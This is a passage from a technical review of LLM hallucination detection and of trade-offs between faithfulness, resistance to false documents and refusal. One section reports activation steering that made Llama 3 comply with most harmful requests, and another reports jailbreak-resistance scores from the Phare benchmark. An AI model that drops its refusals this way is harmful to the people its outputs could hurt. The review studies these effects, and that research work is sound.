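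The last row has the same scores as the first, so no threshold can separate the false answer from the true one. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), also describes methods that reword the question instead of repeating it. These can catch an error that recurs under one wording but not under another.

### How well disagreement finds errors

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

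*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) tested several detectors on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. The counting version of semantic entropy scored between 0.67 and 0.91 across all twelve combinations of model and question set. So within each of these models, the answers that varied more were more often false.

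On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same method scored only 0.43 for Llama 2, 0.54 for Llama 3 and 0.44 for Mistral. A score below 0.5 means that the more stable answers were more often false, as they were for Llama 2 and Mistral. This makes sense if a model has read a popular myth many times and the truth only rarely.

Stable errors can push a detector below chance on other questions too. Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen answers per question and separated the errors that recurred every time from the rest. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the consistent ones. The second score can fall below 0.5, the level of chance, because the sampled answers never disagree when an error is consistent but sometimes disagree a little when the answer is true.

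How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work showed they exist but did not measure what share of all errors passes a consistency check. A figure Althoubi cites from a 2026 study by Ding suggests that the share can be large. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Part of that agreement came from the order of the answer options, and the data came from students' separate test runs, so the exact figure is uncertain.

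### Looking for stubborn errors in the gradient

Liew and colleagues call a false answer "stubborn" if the model gives it confidently and repeats it when sampled again. They suggest that models learn such answers differently from well-supported facts. A model may have memorized the false answer from a few unusual or faulty examples, but seen the fact in many contexts, so that many of its parameters support it.

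The proposed difference is in how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The loss is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. An answer lies in a "flat minimum" if small changes barely raise the loss, and in a "sharp" one if they raise it steeply. Sampling can't distinguish the two, because the loss is low in both.

Measuring the shape directly is expensive, so their method, called EPGS, disturbs the input instead:

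1. The model answers the question, and a separate program finds the name or other key entity in the answer.
2. The method calculates the gradient *g* of the loss on that entity, here with respect to the parameters of the model's last block.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates a new gradient, *g*′.

The score multiplies the size of the first gradient by the change in direction:

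*S* = ‖*g*‖ × [1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)]

If the first gradient has length 2 and the noise hardly turns it, with a cosine of 0.95, the score is 0.1. If the noise turns it further, with a cosine of 0.2, the score is 1.6 and the answer is more suspect.

To test the method on stubborn errors, the researchers drew five answers per question and kept only questions with highly consistent answers, some true and some false. The table gives the AUROC on this subset:

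| | Semantic entropy | Best of six earlier methods | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3, SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

EPGS has the highest score in every row, but its lead is large only on SQuAD. Elsewhere it beats the best earlier method by less than 0.03. Its lead also depends on how false answers are identified. On the complete sets of questions, EPGS came first in all twelve combinations when answers were labelled by similarity of meaning, but in only six when they were labelled by word overlap.

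The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Liew and colleagues measured sharpness directly in Llama 3 for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA. The errors were on average 2.5 times as sharp as the facts, and sharpness correlated at 0.86 with the EPGS score. This supports the explanation for one model and one set of questions.

It is less clear that the noise exposes the sharpness. The theory concerns small disturbances, but the standard noise is 8 to 47 times as large as the representation it disturbs. When the researchers replaced the noise with an added blank space in a further test on the complete sets, the AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in all six cases and rose in three. Because such different disturbances give almost the same result, much of the signal may come from the first factor, ‖*g*‖, which is small when the model gives its own answer a probability close to 1 and so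 partly measures ordinary uncertainty. The mathematical argument also assumes that the undisturbed gradient is zero, in which case the EPGS score would be zero too.

A true but rarely mentioned fact may look just like a stubborn error, because the model has also memorized it from a few examples. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag such facts and consider this acceptable where errors have serious consequences. A true answer can therefore change easily because the fact is rarely mentioned.

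### Certain under one wording, correct under another

A model can be certain of an answer and still change it when the question is reworded. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked each question in a different setting, for example after a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now false. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated true from false answers. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers counted as certain.

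The effect was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these false answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK*, by some of the same researchers, found a similar range of 9% to 43%. It also shows that a small change to the prompt can turn a correct answer into a false one. Asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 answered "polar bear" under a plain prompt. When the prompt also told it to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Across three models, two sets of questions and four kinds of prompt, 4% to 14% of answers that had been consistently correct became false.

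The model repeats these errors under one prompt but answers correctly under another. They are not random, though. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the errors that Llama made with certainty on TriviaQA in two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of its errors of the same size. A detector that rewords the question can catch them only if one of its wordings leads the model to the correct answer.

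Some errors persist however the question is worded. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked 16 models multiple-choice questions in several formats. One question concerned a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options. The instruction-trained version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

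The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the questions. The following figures are for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters:

| | Average accuracy | Questions whose answer changed with the format |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 22.9% |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | 29.0% | 52.3% |

On TruthfulQA, 77.1% of the answers stayed the same in every format, but the model can have answered at most 20.1% of the questions correctly in every format. It therefore gave the same wrong answer each time to at least 57% of the questions. On Med-HALT, changing the format changed more than half of the answers but barely affected overall accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mainly measure consistency, so these detectors should work better on questions like those in Med-HALT.

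### Confident errors from misleading patterns

Training data can also produce stable errors even when it contains no false statements. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of surnames ending in "kov", which often belong to people born in Russia. A model that has learned this pattern may confidently name a Russian birthplace for someone it has never read about. The researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, because the surname doesn't determine the birthplace.

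To control its strength, they invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. They trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, taught them to answer questions about 5,000, and tested detection on people the models had never seen.

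The detectors measured the models' uncertainty or looked for signs of error in their internal activations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most had become unreliable by 0.9. The researchers also trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave that reply less often and recalled fewer facts about familiar people, and the larger models did no better.

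Confidence is a poor guide here. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, even for a person the model has never encountered. A well-calibrated model should therefore be about 90% sure of every such guess, so its confidence can't distinguish the one in ten that is false from the rest.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that approximates very wide neural networks. They assume that the label follows a pattern 99% of the time in some regions of the input and is random in the rest. As the training data grow, the average prediction in a patterned region approaches 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in size. A detector that accepts every prediction above a fixed threshold below 0.98 will eventually accept predictions about unseen examples in these regions. Under the theorem's definition, this is a failure even when the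 prediction is right, which is a stricter standard than counting false answers.

The researchers also tested four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. No one knows ρ for real training data, so they measured how often the entities in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models reported more confidence, and their ten sampled answers agreed more often. In two open models, most detectors performed barely better than chance at the highest level of overlap. Overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ, since two names may also appear together because the answer is true. Still, the results are consistent with those from the invented people, and they show that larger, newer models can also repeat the same wrong answer.

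### Do fragility and hallucination have a common cause?

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, link hallucination to fragility under small changes to the input through an inequality from quantum mechanics. It describes inputs with a high loss, such as images near the boundary between two categories:

Δ*m* × Δ*p* ≥ 1/2

Roughly, Δ*m* is the thickness of the band of ambiguous inputs, and Δ*p* is the spread in how sensitive the loss is to changes in the input. An image classifier with a very thin band must have a large Δ*p*, so a tiny change to an image can reverse its decision. Hallucination is at the opposite extreme, where the prompt constrains the model too little and many continuations seem equally suitable. The theory places reliable behavior between the two extremes, so a model that moves too far from one could end up closer to the other. It therefore does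 not predict that a more robust model hallucinates less.

The inequality is correct, but it implies less than this interpretation suggests. Multiplying the loss by a small enough constant makes every gradient arbitrarily small, and the inequality still holds because Δ*p* also includes the relative change in the loss. The inequality therefore sets no minimum for the gradients that an attacker uses.

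The theory predicts that a language model is more likely to hallucinate when the numbers that represent the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to them point in unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. Their measure predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79). A much simpler measure, the gap between the model's top two scores for the next token, reached 0.685, so the result gives little support to this theory in particular.

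One image classifier, trained to avoid strong links between the input and the gradient, got 77.6% of images right under a standard attack but only 1.3% under another attack of the same strength. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 42% to 44% under both attacks. Training against these links therefore protects against a particular attack more than it makes the classifier robust. No experiment measured fragility and hallucination in the same model, so it remains a conjecture that they share a cause.

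Another possible cause is that a model activates concepts its input doesn't support. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into separate features that often match recognizable concepts. When they shuffled the words of a text, a small language model activated more of these concepts, up to 81 more on average in one of its middle layers. Shuffling images had a similar effect on a vision model, and even pure noise activated recognizable concepts in it. The researchers suggest that a model given unclear input falls back on familiar concepts, which then lead to hallucinations.

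Their second experiment concerns faithfulness directly. Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model, summarized 1,006 articles, and an automatic judge scored each summary from 0 (no hallucination) to 1. The concepts that an article activated explained 27% of the variation in scores among summaries not used to fit the prediction. They also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above or below the median. When the researchers suppressed the ten most influential concepts, the average score of the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Part of that drop could be chance if the summarizer picks its words at random, because the articles with the worst summaries in one run would tend to score lower in the next run anyway.

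The two experiments do not yet link noise to hallucination, because they used different language models and the articles in the second were not shuffled. The prediction also relied on which concepts an article activated rather than how many. A direct test would shuffle or misspell the articles by varying amounts, count the additional concepts activated, and check whether summaries of the articles with more additional concepts also contain more unsupported facts.

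## Can robustness and faithfulness pull against each other?

Robustness and faithfulness can conflict. Training a model to follow the documents it is given makes it less likely to correct false ones, and a change that made one model's answers more truthful also made it comply with harmful requests far more often. These conflicts involve kinds of robustness other than factual robustness.

### A program that ignores its source

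Suppose a program writes "Police have arrested a man" for every article. Misspelling or rewording an article never changes the output, so the program would get a perfect score on a measure of input robustness that checks only whether the output stays the same. Yet the output is unfaithful to almost every article. FailSafeQA avoids this problem because it also checks whether each answer is acceptable. The reward that Con-RAG uses for long answers doesn't, since a model could in principle get the maximum similarity score by giving the same reply to every question.

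A faithful program needs both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance means that harmless changes to the source don't alter the facts in the output. Sensitivity means that when a relevant fact in the source changes, the output changes to match. A program that writes a random name each time lacks invariance, and is no more useful than one that always writes the same name, which lacks sensitivity.

The two requirements conflict when a training method judges changes by their size and not by their meaning. Let *f*(*x*) be the summary of article *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *x*′) be the number of words in which two articles differ. Suppose that training guarantees

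*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ 1

Suppose a summarizer is guaranteed to give the same output when one word of an article changes. If two articles are identical except that one reports one aircraft crashed and the other reports two, the summarizer gives the same number for both and is wrong about at least one. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. Extending the guarantee to more words protects against more typos, but it also covers more pairs of articles that report different facts.

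AdvSeq carries this risk when it trains a summarizer to ignore the difference between "aeroplane" and "aeroplanes". Robustness training may have caused the damage in the image encoders FARE and Sim-CLIP, since LLaVA overlooked many more objects afterward.

A guarantee would not cause this conflict if it covered only changes that preserve the meaning. But these changes are hard to identify automatically, as the reworded questions from Sharma and colleagues showed.

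### When the document is false

It is hardest for a model to stay sensitive to a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. If a document dates Google's founding to 2001 instead of 1998, the model must answer 2001 to pass a test of faithfulness and 1998 to pass a test of resistance to false context.

FaithEval tests faithfulness with about 4,900 examples. In some, the documents lack the answer, and in others they contradict each other. The counterfactual examples give a passage that conflicts with common knowledge, followed by a multiple-choice question. Only the option the passage supports counts as correct, even though it is false.

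*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the two standards diverge. When asked for the true answers without the passages, GPT-4o was right 96.3% of the time. When given the false passages, it chose the answer in the passage only 47.5% of the time. It may therefore have given the true answer despite the passage in up to 52.5% of cases, which FaithEval counts as a failure.

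More knowledge can make this kind of faithfulness harder. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of answers that followed the false passage fell with size, from 56.1% at 7 billion parameters to 51.6% at 14 billion, 47.0% at 32 billion and 45.2% at 72 billion. But this pattern does not hold for all strong models. GPT-5-chat followed FaithEval's documents 92% of the time in Sharma and colleagues' tests, though newer training or a different prompt could explain that.

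### Training a model to follow its documents

Si and colleagues developed CANOE, a training method that rewards a model for using the document it receives. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write passages and 10,000 questions about them. For some questions, the passage states the answer plainly. Some require several steps of reasoning, and some come with irrelevant passages mixed in. For the rest, the passage replaces the true name with a false one, and the model is correct if it answers with the false name.

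For each question, the model writes a long answer and then a short one. The response earns a point if the short answer matches the expected name exactly. To check the long answer, the method gives it to the model in place of the original passage. If the model can still find the correct short answer, the response earns another point. It also earns a point for using the correct format. Training favors responses that earn more points than the model's other responses to the same question.

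The table shows how three models changed. FiQA asks about true documents, and an automatic checker, MiniCheck, judged whether every statement in an XSum summary had support in the article:

| | FaithEval: follows the false passage | FiQA: correct answers from true documents | XSum: fully supported summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52.0% → 74.6% | 59.3% → 84.9% | 64.2% → 74.4% |
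| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 56.1% → 70.5% | 68.4% → 83.5% | 63.4% → 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 51.6% → 67.4% | 61.4% → 88.5% | 68.2% → 75.7% |

Training on false passages contributed to the better summaries. Llama's average share of fully supported responses across XSum and two other writing tasks was 66.6% before any training and 74.6% after it. When Si and colleagues replaced the false passages with the same number of true ones, the share after training was 69.7%. Practice in accepting false documents therefore seems to account for about 5 of the 8 points gained. However, removing either the irrelevant passages or the multi-step questions also lowered the share by several points, so these contributions overlap.

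Here faithfulness conflicts with resistance to false context. Llama could have given the true answer to at most 48.0% of the FaithEval questions before training and at most 25.4% afterwards. Si and colleagues report that the trained models answer about as accurately as before when they have no document. The models seem to have kept their knowledge, but they use it less when a document contradicts it.

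The result also depends on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions lowered Llama's FaithEval score to 43.0%. An earlier method, Context-DPO, raised Llama's accuracy on another set of false documents from 58.2% to 72.9% but lowered its FaithEval score to 37.5%. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model copied fragments of the document even when the task called for a full response. Its average quality score on the writing tasks was 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the complete method.

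*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides a much larger dataset for this kind of training. It takes questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and replaces the name, date or number that answers each one in the passage with another of the same type. In one passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette, and "Kiyomori" becomes the expected answer. Its program produced 99,094 such examples from 174,640 questions and discarded most of the other questions because it could not recognize their answers as names or numbers.

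Some of the altered passages are implausible, such as one in which the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois". A model might learn from these to follow a document only when something in it looks odd. Ju and colleagues checked 200 examples automatically and all passed, but all 200 came from SQuAD. One of their printed examples from TriviaQA gives "Sri Lanka" as the faithful answer, but its passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. If this is more than a printing error, some examples would train a model to contradict its source.

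### Letting the user choose

A user who asks about the terms of a contract wants the model to follow the contract, while one who asks for a historical date usually wants the right date, even if the search results give a different one. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for both cases, called intent-guided decoding. It needs no training, but the prompt has to state whether the user wants an answer that follows the context or one that is factually correct.

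For each token, the method calculates three sets of probabilities. One comes from the user's prompt with the document (*P*ᵤ), one from an instruction to follow the most relevant part of the document (*P*_doc), and one from the model's memory without any document (*P*_mem). It combines them as

*P*(*w*) ∝ *P*ᵤ(*w*) × [*P*_doc(*w*) / *P*_mem(*w*)]^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the document, and a negative λ moves it towards memory. For the question about Google, with each year treated as one token and invented numbers, the effect is large:

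| | 2001 (in the document) | 1998 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Document only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Memory only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Combined, λ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Combined, λ = −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

To set λ, the method first sets trust in the document at 0.9 if the user wants it followed and 0.3 if the user wants the truth. It then adjusts this value according to how certain the model is when answering with the document and when answering from memory. When the two hardly differ, λ stays near zero. A separate step gives the answer from memory outright if the model strongly prefers it and answers consistently when asked in three different ways.

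Jin and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions with sound documents and three with false ones. An answer to a question with a false document counts as correct if it gives the user what they asked for, either the truth or the document's version. The table compares ordinary generation with the new method, averaged over the three sets:

| | Truth wanted, false documents | Truth wanted, sound documents | Document wanted, false documents | Document wanted, sound documents |
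|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 17.3% → 65.7% | 84.7% → 82.3% | 81.7% → 86.4% | 84.3% → 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 30.0% → 73.9% | 86.2% → 81.4% | 82.5% → 90.1% | 85.9% → 86.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.6% → 58.8% | 83.7% → 79.7% | 78.4% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 81.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 13.4% → 42.6% | 71.9% → 69.1% | 79.4% → 81.3% | 74.8% → 73.9% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 32.5% → 56.9% | 81.3% → 77.3% | 81.3% → 84.4% | 81.3% → 80.6% |

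The first column shows that asking a model for the truth does little to stop a false document from misleading it. On one set of well-known facts, Qwen3 was right 84.6% of the time without a document. With a false document, it was right only 10.0% of the time, although the prompt warned that the document might be misleading. The new method raised its accuracy with the false document to 75.4%, the largest gain in the study. The smallest gain on false documents was 13.0 points, for Llama on another set.

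When the user wants the truth, the method loses 0.6 to 7.2 points on the individual sets with sound documents. Averaged over the five models, it gains about 34 points on false documents and loses about 3.6 on sound ones, so it gives more correct answers overall only if at least one document in ten is false. This threshold ranges from about 5% to 15% for the individual models. Many collections probably contain a smaller share of false documents than that. The false documents in these tests also concern facts that the models often know, and the method can't recover a fact that the model never learned.

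The conflict largely disappears when the user wants the model to follow the document. The models followed false documents as often as before or up to 18 points more often, and their accuracy on sound documents changed by −3.4 to +1.8 points.

The method makes the choice between document and memory explicit, but a wrong choice still does harm. Jin and colleagues found that a larger maximum λ helped when documents were false and hurt when they were accurate.

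### Truthfulness and refusal

Faithfulness can also conflict with robustness in the safety sense, which means refusing harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* reports that two existing methods for making answers more truthful also made Llama 3 comply with more harmful requests.

To study this more closely, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model on false answers to questions from TruthfulQA. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activations that leads towards hallucination. They then shifted the activations the opposite way by varying amounts, and measured the model's accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions and its compliance with two sets of harmful requests:

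| Size of the shift | Correct on TruthfulQA | Complies: AdvBench | Complies: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The first two steps hardly change either behavior. After that, accuracy rises by a few points per step while refusal collapses. A shift this large could also disturb the model in ways unrelated to truthfulness. Shifting the activations equally far in a random direction would show how much of the collapse comes from the size of the shift alone.

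A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations elsewhere. The paper's example of a "truthful" response lists crime rates including 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 people. The model probably invented these figures, since their digits repeat so regularly, whereas a refusal would have contained no false figures.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* attributes the conflict to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a wrong answer and of a right answer fell:

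influence = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

A positive value means the head supports the wrong answer. A similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies identified the heads that support refusal. Some heads appeared on both lists, and shifting the model towards truthfulness weakened them. When the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

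This confirms that these heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had selected them partly for that reason. It doesn't show that a model must lose its refusals to become more truthful.

The proposed remedy in fact suggests that it need not. A sparse autoencoder separates the features in the shared heads, and the researchers keep those related to refusal. During later training, they remove from each update *g* the part that would change these features:

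*g*′ = *g* − (projection of *g* onto the refusal features)

They tested this while training Llama 3 on everyday reasoning questions:

| | Reasoning accuracy | Correct on TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Complies: AdvBench | Complies: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Standard training (LoRA) | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

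The protected model kept refusing harmful requests and became slightly more truthful. With harmful examples mixed into the training data, standard training raised compliance on AdvBench to 55.2%, while the protected model stayed at 4.0%. But the researchers applied the remedy only to ordinary training, so they did not show that it can preserve refusal under the large shifts that had destroyed it.

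### Hallucination and jailbreak scores in Phare

If truthfulness and refusal generally conflicted, jailbreaks (attempts to get a harmful answer that a model would normally refuse) should succeed more often against models that hallucinate less. The Phare benchmark tests models for both hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks. Its developer, Giskard, sells testing services for AI systems, so it profits from concern about their failures. Google DeepMind helps fund the benchmark, which includes its models.

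*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the original tests of 17 models. Its hallucination tests mostly measure factuality, for example whether a model rejects a false claim. Ten of the models corrected false claims significantly less often when the user sounded confident, with a drop of up to 15%. Eleven were significantly less resistant to misinformation when told to answer briefly, with a drop of up to 20%.

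The paper has no jailbreak test, but it does test whether models discourage dangerous behavior, such as extreme dieting. Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* listed scores for 17 models in July 2025. The table shows the best and worst models, assuming that the leaderboard gives its scores in the order hallucination, harmful content and bias:

| | Hallucination | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.7% (1st) | 95.4% (3rd) |
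| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.9% (2nd) | 95.5% (2nd) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% (3rd) | 96.8% (1st) |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.4% (15th) | 77.3% (17th) |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | 73.9% (16th) | 92.8% (6th) |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 69.5% (17th) | 91.4% (9th) |

Across all 17 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.61, so models that hallucinate less also tend to be safer. Part of this link could come from the judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which decided by majority vote and may have favored their own answers on both tests. Among the other 14 models, the correlation is 0.50, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). Both correlations are positive, so there is no sign of a conflict.

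Jailbreak scores match the hallucination rankings less consistently. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, a post for Giskard, Berenstein (2025) reports that every Anthropic model scored above 75% on jailbreak resistance. Every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro scored below 50%, and some scored as low as 27%. Anthropic's models also did well on hallucination in July, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked third on hallucination despite the company's generally low jailbreak scores. The post gives ranges for these companies instead of a score for each model, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation between jailbreak resistance and hallucination.

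Changes over time also suggest that the two abilities are largely separate. According to Berenstein, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were hardly better on hallucination than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was the only Google model that did not score low on jailbreak resistance. These models are no longer the newest. By July 2026 Phare covered 71 models, and Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*, an online event announcement, describes a widening gap between providers.

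### Factual robustness depends on the source

None of these conflicts counts against the hypothesis of Wu and colleagues, because a model can't achieve factual robustness by ignoring its source. Suppose one version of an article says that Zac Goldsmith wins the Conservative nomination, and a second version swaps his name with Sadiq Khan's. If a summarizer ignores the article, the probability it gives each name doesn't change between versions. If "Zac Goldsmith" has the higher probability, the attack succeeds on the second version, and if "Sadiq Khan" does, it succeeds on the first. Unless the names are exactly tied, the attack success rate on such pairs is at least 50%. A program that always gives the same output would therefore do badly on this test, even though it is perfectly stable under every rewording.

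The original test doesn't use such pairs, so background knowledge may have lowered some models' attack success rates. Faithfulness-QA could supply them, since each example includes both the original and the altered passage. The test could then compare the false name in the altered passage with the true name. For the passage about Lourdes, it would measure whether the model gives "Kiyomori" a higher probability than "Saint Bernadette". This would also extend the test to names that the source doesn't contain.

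A model that passed would be factually robust and faithful, but it would have no resistance to false context. These two kinds of robustness therefore conflict when a document is false, and faithfulness goes with factual robustness. The refusal experiments don't bear on the hypothesis either, because they didn't measure how a model ranks names or numbers from a source. But the hypothesis is only about faithfulness, so if the document is wrong and the reader wants the truth, a model that is better at resisting unfaithful spans will repeat the document's errors more reliably.
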